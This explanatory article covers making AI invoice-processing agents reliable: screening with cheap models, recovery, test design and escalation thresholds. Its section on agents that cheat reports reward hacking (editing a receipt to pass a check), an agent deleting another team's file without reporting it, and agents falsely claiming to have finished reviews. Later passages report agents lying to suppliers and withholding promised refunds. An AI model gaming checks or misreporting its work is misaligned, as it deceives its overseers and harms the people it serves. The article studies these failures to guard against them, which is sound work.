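A company can save money by having a cheap model screen the work and send only doubtful cases to a more capable one. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou et al., 2026) tested this arrangement with Jev, a model that chooses between fixed options and writes no text. If Jev approves the work, the workflow continues. Otherwise, a full language model reviews the work and either accepts it or explains what needs fixing.

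Let *π* be the share of work that contains an error, *r* the share of those errors that the screen catches, and *f* the share of correct work that it flags by mistake. The screen forwards the errors it catches and its false alarms to the judge, which together make up *πr* + (1 − *π*)*f* of all work. The remaining errors, *π*(1 − *r*) of all work, never reach the judge.

The researchers measured *r* and *f* on 150 maths problems and 150 programming tasks, with and without planted errors:

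| Model doing the check | Errors caught, maths | Errors caught, programming | Correct work flagged, maths | Correct work flagged, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 95.3% | 91.3% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| Full language model | 96.7% | 92.0% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Small language model (Qwen3-1.7B) | 61.3% | 44.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The small model hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it missed more than half of the programming errors. A company that judges its error checker by how little staff complain about it might choose this model despite the errors it misses.

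At the programming rates, if 250 of 10,000 invoices were wrong, Jev would catch 228 of the errors and miss 22. It would also flag 650 correct invoices, so it would forward 878 invoices, about 9% of the total, to the judge. If a screening call costs 0.2 cents and a judge's call costs 10 cents (both illustrative), checking would cost $108 a month, compared with $1,000 if the judge read every invoice.

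The judge also misses some of the errors it receives. On its own, it would miss 20 of the 250. The combination would miss about 22 if the two models mostly miss the same errors, but about 40 if their misses are independent. Missing 20 more errors than the judge alone would cost $2,000, more than twice the saving on judging. But if the models' false alarms are independent, there would be far fewer needless reviews, since both models would have to flag an invoice before a clerk saw it. The company can't tell from the models' separate scores which effect is larger, so it has to test them together on the same invoices.

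The saving also depends on how much of the work is wrong. Compared with a full language model judging everything, screening with Jev used 24–29% fewer language-model tokens on clean work, but only 15–22% fewer on work with planted errors. If half the invoices were wrong, the screen would forward 49% of them.

Wang, Lou and colleagues warn that planted errors can't show how common errors are in ordinary work. The manufacturer would have to estimate that from its own invoices. It would also have to remeasure the detection rate, because an expired amendment may be harder to spot than an error planted in a maths problem.

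### Retrying, replanning and restoring

Once a check finds an error, the harness has to choose a response that removes it. Retrying the same step works for temporary faults, such as a contract server that times out, but a retried payment must carry its original idempotency key.

If the agent's approach was wrong, the harness should remove the false information from the context, along with anything the agent concluded from it, before the agent makes a new plan. For example, if the agent used an expired amendment to calculate a maximum price, the harness should delete both the amendment and the price. If it deletes only the amendment, the agent may still use the old maximum.

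The harness can also restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state. This removes errors that arose after the checkpoint. But errors tend to arise early, so a recent checkpoint will often contain the error too. For example, a checkpoint from step 15 won't help if the agent opened the wrong contract at step 4.

Wang and colleagues cite a study in which the same recovery intervention rescued some runs and disrupted others. In another test, researchers placed agents in 2,250 computer desktop states that already contained an error, and the agents recognised it at most 44% of the time. After any recovery, the harness should therefore reread the outside record instead of asking the agent whether the problem is solved.

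### Why a checkpoint doesn't return the money

Suppose the agent pays the $2,080 bracket invoice, and a check then finds that the amendment covers a different part. The company owed only $2,000. The harness restores a checkpoint from before the payment, corrects the price and lets the agent continue. If the harness relies on the agent's own record of what it has paid, this happens:

| Moment | Agent's record | Money sent to the supplier |
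|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Invoice unpaid | $0 |
| After the first payment | $2,080 paid | $2,080 |
| After restoring the checkpoint | Invoice unpaid | $2,080 |
| After the second payment | $2,000 paid | $4,080 |

Restoring the checkpoint has increased the overpayment from $80 to $2,080. Wang and colleagues describe a security study of five agent frameworks in which researchers demonstrated this kind of error, a double payment after a rollback.

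An idempotency key calculated from the supplier and invoice number would stop the second payment, but it wouldn't recover the $80 overpayment. The harness also needs a log of outside effects that it keeps when it restores the agent. When the restored agent tries to pay, the harness can return the recorded result, $2,080 paid, so that the agent can deal with the overpayment.

Getting the money back takes a new action in the outside world, which software engineers call a compensating action. Before the payment batch leaves at 5 p.m., a clerk can cancel the payment and issue the right one. After that, the company has to ask the supplier for a refund or deduct $80 from a later invoice, which can fail if the supplier disputes the contract or never sends another invoice. A six-minute correction before 5 p.m. costs $5, compared with the illustrative $100 for an error found later.

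If the agent can't establish what happened, or if the correction needs the supplier's consent, it should hand the case to a clerk. The clerk needs the payment reference, the amount, the evidence of an error and a list of everything the agent has already tried. A clerk who sees only a note saying "payment failed" may create another duplicate. The company also has to decide when the agent should hand over a case before anything has gone wrong, which depends on the cost of reviews.

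### Agents that cheat or skip checks

An agent can also pass a check without doing the work. Suppose the harness closes an invoice only when its quantity matches the warehouse receipt. If the agent can edit the receipt, it could change 380 to 400 to match the invoice. Researchers call this reward hacking, whether or not it would count as deception if a person did it.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives current figures for how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

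OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rates vary so much among Google's models that a company needs the figure for the exact model it uses.

These rates don't directly predict how often an agent would cheat on the manufacturer's invoices. Gray Swan built its scenarios to reveal cheating, while many of the invoices offer no reason or opportunity to cheat. An agent with a low rate could still cheat more often on difficult invoices. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that scored the result. Models that almost never cheated on the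 standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

Simple changes to the environment that closed off the shortcuts cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed just as many tasks. For the invoice agent, similar changes would be to make warehouse receipts read-only and to run the quantity check in software the agent can't edit.

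Cheating that remains possible can be hard to count. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested several ways of detecting it in programming tasks. A model judge worked very well in clear cases, and adding tests that the agent hadn't seen improved detection only slightly. The UK AI Security Institute also uses a model to look for cheating in the full records of runs, and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that in 72% of cheating episodes the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. A monitor can use this reasoning to detect cheating, but the reasoning might also persuade the monitor that the shortcut was acceptable.

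Agents also skip checks without tampering with anything. In a study that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed the review was complete or didn't disclose the gap. The harness can catch this cheaply because it logs every tool call. If the agent says it compared the invoice with the contract but never opened the contract, the harness can block the payment without using a judge.

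### Neglected checks in teams of agents

Adding agents to check one another doesn't reliably fix this, and dividing the work can make the problem worse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a balance between the two.

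With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A single agent's good result therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will do, and neither does a team's good result on a different task.

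Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its part and none takes charge of the whole. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software, notice harmful results or try to fix them. Across the models, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to about four when the researchers accounted for these three behaviours statistically. The same explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

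Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Programmers or separate reviewers check each part | No reliable improvement |
| Reviewers also consider the safety of the whole system | No reliable improvement |
| A group chat for all agents | Partial improvement for some models on sepsis |
| One agent leads on safety and may change any part | Often helped, but unevenly |
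| The manager writes down the safety requirements first | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| A safety lead and written requirements together | The most reliable improvement |

Combining a lead with written requirements brought teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. On the recommender task, it brought teams within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained eight points behind. The lead seemed to make teams more likely to test the whole system and act on what they found, while the written requirements seemed to make individual decisions more cautious.

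The study covers only Claude models, and another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour. The tasks also forced a choice between safety and cost, because catching more sepsis cases meant paying to treat more patients. A team of agents processing invoices may not face such a stark conflict, but it can divide responsibility just as badly. If one agent reads the invoice, another compares the records and a third prepares the payment, each may do its part correctly while none checks whether the company owes the money. The manufacturer could avoid this by using a single agent, since each invoice is a small job. If it uses a team, one agent should be responsible for the whole invoice, with access to every document and the authority to stop the payment.

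## Testing whether the agent is reliable enough

Before the manufacturer lets its invoice agent pay anyone, it needs to know how often the agent gets a payment wrong. Many companies never measure this, and most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had no set of test cases with known answers.

Test results also need to help someone fix the agent. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from early 2025 with 19 practitioners about how they tested products built on language models. Some had collected results but couldn't act on them, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document search or the model. The manufacturer's harness should therefore record which amendment the agent opened and what maximum price it calculated, so that whoever finds a wrong payment can see which step to fix.

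### Choosing the cases and the right answers

The people who know the work have to define a correct result. For an invoice, the clerk and the purchasing manager might require exactly one payment in the finance system, for the amount owed, to the right supplier. They also have to decide how to count invoices that the agent hands to a clerk. The agent is correct to hand over an invoice with two conflicting amendments, but handing over an exact match wastes $5, even though it doesn't cause a wrong payment. The test should count correct, wrong and handed-over invoices separately, because an agent that handed over everything would make no errors. The company should also set the acceptable error rate before anyone sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to accept whatever rate the agent achieved.

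The cases should be real invoices that the developers didn't use when they wrote the agent's instructions. A random sample will contain few of the rare kinds. If credit notes make up 1% of invoices, a random sample of 299 will contain about three, and has a 5% chance of containing none. The company can test more of the rare kinds and then weight the results by how often each kind occurs, as in this illustrative example:

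| Kind of invoice | Invoices a month | Tested | Wrong in the test | Expected errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 9,000 | 200 | 1 | 45 |
| Exceptions, such as credit notes | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 100 |

The agent got 21 of the 400 test invoices (5.25%) wrong, but its estimated error rate on a normal month's work is only 1.45%. The table also shows that a tenth of the invoices would account for more than two-thirds of the errors.

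### How many invoices to test

If the agent's true error rate is *e*, it has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of getting *n* independent cases right. To support the claim that its error rate is below *e* with 95% confidence, the company needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%. The required number is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *e*), rounded up. With the illustrative six minutes and $5 per invoice, an expert's work on the answers would cost:

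| Error rate to rule out | Invoices needed, with no errors | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 6 | $295 |
| 1% | 299 | 30 | $1,495 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 | $14,975 |

Six minutes may not be enough, because the expert has to work out the answer without seeing the agent's. If a second expert independently does the same, the work in the last row takes about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks for one person.

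These are the smallest possible tests, and a good agent can easily fail them. An agent with an error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 invoices right. Even at 0.1%, its chance is 74%. A company that wants to allow for one error needs 473 invoices to support the same claim, and 628 if it allows for two. It has to choose the number of invoices in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps adding invoices until the agent passes.

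Each figure also applies only to the mix of invoices in the sample. To show that the error rate is below 1% for each of five kinds of invoice, the company needs 1,495 invoices and about 150 hours of expert time. It can reuse the experts' answers when it changes the model, and rerunning 299 invoices costs about $150 at the illustrative 50 cents each. But if developers keep adjusting the agent to fix its mistakes on those invoices, they will need new invoices to test it.

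### Repeating the same invoice

Once an expert has worked out the right answer for an invoice, the company can run the agent on it many times at little cost. Pass^k is the probability that all *k* attempts at the same case succeed. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Developers also use pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is above 99.99%. Pass@k is useful if something can pick out the successful attempt, but it doesn't suit unattended payments, which have to be right the first time.

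Errors cluster in hard cases, so repeated attempts at the same case are not independent. *Beyond pass@1* cites a test in which GPT-4o, now a very old model, completed retail customer-service tasks 61% of the time. It succeeded eight times in a row on 25% of the tasks, compared with the 2% expected if every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent.

To estimate pass^k, the company should run each invoice more than *k* times and calculate the share of groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. For example, ten runs contain 120 groups of three. If eight runs succeeded, 56 of those groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that invoice is 47%. The company then averages the estimates for all the invoices.

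In normal use, the agent handles each invoice once, so the number of wrong payments depends on its average success rate, not on pass^k. Pass^k is useful because it shows whether the errors change from run to run or recur on the same invoices, in which case the agent needs a better instruction or a clerk should handle those invoices.

Repeated runs of the same invoices can't replace tests on new ones. Running 60 invoices five times each gives 300 results, but they carry about as much information as 300/(1 + 4*ρ*) separate invoices, where *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same invoice. With a correlation of 0.8, that is about 71 invoices, far fewer than the 299 needed to rule out a 1% error rate.

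### Changing the conditions, then going live

The company can also reuse the answers to test the agent under different conditions. It can reword the instructions, reorder the columns on an invoice, write the date in another format or make the contract server time out. The right payment usually stays the same, but if the server never recovers, the agent should hand the invoice to a person.

Next, the agent can work alongside the clerks with its payment tool switched off. The clerks shouldn't see its proposals, because they might go along with them. A month of this costs $5,000 in model use and produces 10,000 comparisons without adding to the clerks' work. If the agent and the clerks disagree on 400 invoices, an expert can settle those for $2,000. The expert should also check 299 of the invoices on which they agree, for about $1,500, since both may have used the same expired amendment.

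This trial can't show how the agent behaves when its actions have consequences, because the agent never has to deal with a payment that times out or a supplier who disputes the amount. The company therefore needs to start live use with a small share of invoices, such as 500 a month. It should choose them at random, because good results on easy invoices are weak evidence that the agent can handle the rest.

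Clerks can check the first 100 live payments before the 5 p.m. batch goes out, with an agreed rule for stopping the trial, such as finding four wrong payments. That rule would stop an agent with a 1% error rate less than 2% of the time and one with a 5% error rate 74% of the time. Because some errors surface only when a supplier complains, the company should wait several weeks before giving the agent more invoices.

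### The Princeton reliability study

The broadest study of agents under repeated and changed conditions comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They divided reliability into four parts:

| Part | What it covers | How they measured it |
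|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when conditions change | Reworded requests, different data formats and failing tools |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is | GPT-4o read the records of the runs |

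The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and used two benchmarks. τ-bench simulates customers who want to change or cancel flights, then checks the airline's database. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files or calculations.

The researchers measured consistency of outcomes by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of successful runs, and averaging the results. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Two agents with 90% accuracy can therefore score differently. One that always fails the same tenth of the tasks scores 1, while one with a 90% chance of success on every task scores about 0.71 on average when each task is run five times.

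Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability) improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Even the newest models still produced inconsistent outcomes, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task. They had set the models' randomness setting to zero where they could, so much of the variation came from sources a customer can't control, such as rounding and server load. The agents generally chose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. When an agent processes an invoice, a different order of searches is harmless if the payment is the same.

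In the robustness tests, most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but some did noticeably worse when GPT-4o rewrote the request the way a hurried person might type it. The drops were larger on GAIA, where misreading the question can lead the agent to search for the wrong thing. The fault test was probably too easy. The researchers made 20% of tool calls fail, but according to their published pseudocode, the software around the tool retried up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about one fault in ten would have remained after three retries, so the agent would have seen a failure in roughly 2% of calls.

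Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. But the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund, the kind of mistake that matters most to the manufacturer. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes serious harm the other 1% would still score well on average.

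The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. It also used only 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. By the formula above, even a perfect result on 26 independent tasks would rule out only error rates of 11% or more.

### Calibration and discrimination

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. If a well-calibrated agent reports 90% confidence on a set of invoices, it gets about 90% of them right. Discrimination is how well the agent's confidence separates correct work from wrong work. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

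An agent can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the invoice agent gets 97.5% of invoices right and reports 97.5% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't use its confidence to find the 250 wrong invoices among 10,000. If another agent reported 60% on every correct invoice and 50% on every wrong one, a clerk could find every error by checking the invoices marked 50%, even though the agent would be poorly calibrated.

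Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. The improvement on τ-bench was of limited practical use. Keeping only the answers each agent was most confident in raised accuracy modestly for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but for most models it worked no better than choosing answers at random.

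A combined score can hide this problem. Rabanser and colleagues measure overall predictability as 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). The agent that always reports 97.5% would score 0.976. An agent that reported 95% on every correct invoice and 30% on every wrong one would score 0.995. The scores are almost equal, but only the second agent's confidence would help a clerk find errors. A company with a fairly accurate agent should therefore measure discrimination separately.

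### When the expected answer is wrong

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found mistakes in 24 of them, such as wrong expected answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 with results on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was much higher on the sound tasks. Predictability improved for almost every agent, mainly because of calibration. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the expected answer is wrong. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, probably because an agent can give the same answer every time whether or not the benchmark accepts it.

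The manufacturer's experts will make mistakes too. If 1% of their answers are wrong, a perfect agent would appear to fail about three of 299 invoices, and would have only a 5% chance of a flawless score. Someone should recheck every invoice where the agent's answer differs from the expected one. This won't catch invoices where the expert and the agent made the same mistake, which is another reason to have a second expert work out some of the answers independently.

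### Would a better model make these measures unnecessary?

As long as models make mistakes, developers need to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They need to know whether a model fails on different tasks each time or on a recognisable group of tasks, in which case they can fix the failures or withhold those tasks from it. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that is always right, since it would also be consistent and could truthfully report 100% confidence every time. But they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

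The objection is stronger for consistency than for predictability. Under the study's formula, an agent with 90% accuracy can't have a true consistency below 0.64, and one with 99% accuracy can't fall below 0.96. As models become more accurate, they will therefore become more consistent almost automatically. But higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better discrimination. An invoice agent that is right 99% of the time still makes 100 errors a month, and its confidence may not help anyone find them.

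Rabanser and colleagues also discuss the objection that reliability isn't always desirable. For example, someone brainstorming with an agent wants different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that users leave out measures that don't suit their purpose. The manufacturer could ignore the order of the agent's searches but would still care about large swings in cost.

### Reliability on longer tasks

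*Beyond pass@1* examines how reliability changes as tasks get longer. The researchers built 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and grouped them by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to more than two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs.

The paper proposes four measures. The reliability decay curve shows how success falls as tasks lengthen. The graceful degradation score gives partial credit for finished parts of a task. The variance amplification factor compares how much results vary on long and short tasks. The meltdown onset point is meant to mark the step at which an agent's behaviour becomes incoherent.

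The decay curve matters most when choosing a model. GLM-4.5 Air had the best success rate on the shortest tasks (94.9%) but fell to fourth on the longest (66.7%). Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were almost equal on the shortest tasks, at 74.7% and 75.8%, but scored 54.5% and 34.3% on the longest. The manufacturer therefore shouldn't choose a model for 20-step invoices based on its results on much shorter tasks.

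How much scores fell on longer tasks also depended heavily on the type of work. The average partial-credit score for programming fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the score for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that took a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls. These results are encouraging for invoices, which also involve extracting and comparing information from documents. But partial credit can be misleading for payments, because an agent can earn it by reading the invoice, finding the order and confirming the delivery, and still make a wrong payment that costs $100.

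The other two measures are less convincing. The paper presents high variance on long tasks as a sign of capability, because the strongest models had it and the weakest didn't. But the variance of a pass-or-fail result depends largely on the success rate. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93.3% of the shorter tasks and 83.2% of the longer ones. Those rates alone imply a variance ratio of about 2.2, close to the reported 2.5, so the measure adds little information beyond the success rates.

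The meltdown measure flags an agent when the variety of tools in its last five calls exceeds 1.711 bits, which requires at least four different tools. An invoice agent could trigger it just by reading the invoice, fetching the order, searching the contracts and checking the date. An agent stuck repeating one call would not trigger it. Two of the strongest models had the most meltdowns (19% and 13% of runs on the longest tasks), but this may only mean that they used a wider range of tools.

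The second harness gave each agent a notepad for recording observations. The notepad didn't clearly help any of the ten models on the longer tasks and hurt six of them, which fits the mixed results for notes elsewhere. The models all have open weights and are now old. The harness also stopped runs that used too many tokens, so part of the drop on long tasks may come from that limit.

In a trial run before the main study, three models on free accounts used up their daily allowance after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. Any company could have this problem, so the manufacturer should count every invoice it gave the agent, including those the agent never finished.

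### How current models do on real work

The strongest models still fall short of a skilled employee on many kinds of office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company that used the index to choose between them would miss that difference.

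On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a company shouldn't let an agent grade its own work. However, two Claude models performed at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre.

An average of 82% doesn't mean that 82% of the work is ready to use. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains this using an earlier round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the grading criteria, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. That round used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding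 about the models it was testing. An employee would have had to notice this and redo the experiment.

The scores also exclude a simple chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers keep removing tasks once models can do them, the average score will understate how much work a company can automate.

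The gap between partial and complete success was even larger in AA-Briefcase, which tests models on multi-week projects using thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable, had the highest average score but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

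The invoice agent may succeed despite these results. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or learning a style from examples. Most invoices have one right answer, and software can check much of it.

Having an agent run a whole business tests whether it keeps making sound decisions over weeks or months. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. In the first phase, in 2025, the shop lost money. Claude sold some items below cost, let people talk it into discounts, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. For the second phase, later that year, Anthropic used newer models, added better tools for tracking customers and stock, and had the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money,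 but staff could still persuade the agent to make bad deals. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

Vending-Bench, the simulated vending-machine business, also changed between versions. The second version, from late 2025, gives the agent $500 and a simulated year, and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The best models at its launch finished with about $5,000. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, but Andon Labs, which runs the test, reported that the model had lied to suppliers and promised customers refunds that it never paid. Keeping that money raised the final balance, so a company that judged its agent by profit alone would have counted the unpaid refunds as a success.

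## Deciding which cases a person should see

Escalation means passing a case or a decision from the agent to a person. Having clerks review all 10,000 of the manufacturer's invoices would cost $50,000 a month, far more than the agent's errors cost, but reviewing none would let every error through. The company should escalate an invoice when a clerk's six-minute review, which costs $5, is likely to prevent a larger loss.

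### When a review pays for itself

Suppose an agent has handled an invoice correctly with probability *p*, a review costs *c*, and an undetected error costs *w*. Accepting the invoice without review costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average, while reviewing it costs *c* if reviewers fix every error. Review is therefore cheaper when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*w*. With a $5 review and a $100 error, that threshold is 95%. An invoice with a 90% chance of being right costs $10 on average to accept without review and $5 to review.

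Reviewers also miss errors. If they fix a share *f* of the errors and leave correct work alone, the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*fw*). For reviewers who fix 90% of errors, the threshold is 94.4%, only slightly lower than it would be if they fixed every error.

The cost of an error matters much more. With the same reviewers, the threshold is 99.4% for a payment where a mistake would cost $1,000 and 72% for one where it would cost $20. If a mistake would cost less than $5.56, a review isn't worth paying for. The company should set different thresholds for large and small payments.

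The illustrative test results from the previous section show how much the choice is worth. The agent got 99.5% of the 9,000 exact matches right and 90% of the 1,000 exceptions, such as credit notes. If clerks fix nine errors in ten, the monthly costs are:

| What clerks review | Reviews | Remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $14,500 | $14,500 |
| Exceptions only | $5,000 | $5,500 | $10,500 |
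| Everything | $50,000 | $1,450 | $51,450 |

Reviewing an exact match costs $5 and prevents an average of 45 cents in errors. If the company knew which 145 invoices were wrong, it could review only those and cut its total cost to $2,175. Better information about which invoices are wrong is therefore worth up to about $8,300 a month.

### What overconfidence does

*p* is unknown, so the harness has to use an estimate, such as the agent's stated confidence. If the estimate is always ten percentage points too high, a threshold of 95% accepts every invoice whose true *p* is at least 85%. Accepting an invoice with a *p* of 86% costs $14 on average, while a review costs $5. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a constant bias in either direction raises costs, and that the cost grows with the size of the bias.

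Overconfidence can cost more than underconfidence. A needless review wastes at most $5, while accepting an invoice that is certain to be wrong wastes $95.

An agent's estimate of its own success can be heavily biased. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances before, during and after a task, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. A company can correct a constant bias by subtracting it from every score, but this won't work if the agent is overconfident about credit notes and underconfident about foreign currencies.

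### Letting the model decide when to ask

A company could let the agent decide when to ask for help, instead of comparing a score with a threshold in software. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used records of real human decisions to test how eight models make this choice. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

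Each prompt included a hint about how predictable the case was, such as that applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved 91% of the time. After making its prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This is its implicit threshold, and the formula above gives the cost of an error that would justify it:

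| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

The basic prompt didn't mention costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong for the test. But the thresholds differ widely, even between models from the same developer, and neither model size nor architecture predicted them. An undetected invoice error costs as much as 20 reviews. At that ratio, six of the eight models would accept too many invoices, and the other two would escalate more than half regardless of accuracy.

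The researchers also removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%. But in individual conditions, its estimate ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. An average over all the manufacturer's invoices could hide similar errors on particular kinds of invoice.

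Stating the costs helped, mainly when the model also reasoned before choosing. In this test, the prompt said that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%. The table gives the share of choices that were correct at that threshold:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
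| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy given in the hint, calculated the expected cost of an error and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model then chose correctly at least 98% of the time, including on film preferences, which weren't in its training data. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48–68% of the time at the four-to-one ratio. It had learned the arithmetic, which a harness can do in one line of code, but it still couldn't judge its own accuracy.

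The models are small or dated, and each task was a single yes-or-no prediction, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current agent would handle a 20-step invoice. They are still a good reason to put the threshold in software, where it can't change unnoticed when the model is replaced.

### Scale AI's READY procedure

A threshold based on costs requires a believable probability for each case. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, avoid this requirement by choosing the threshold from results. Their method, developed at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations for AI, starts with the reliability that the agent and reviewers must reach together:

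reliability = accepted share × accuracy of accepted cases + reviewed share × accuracy after review

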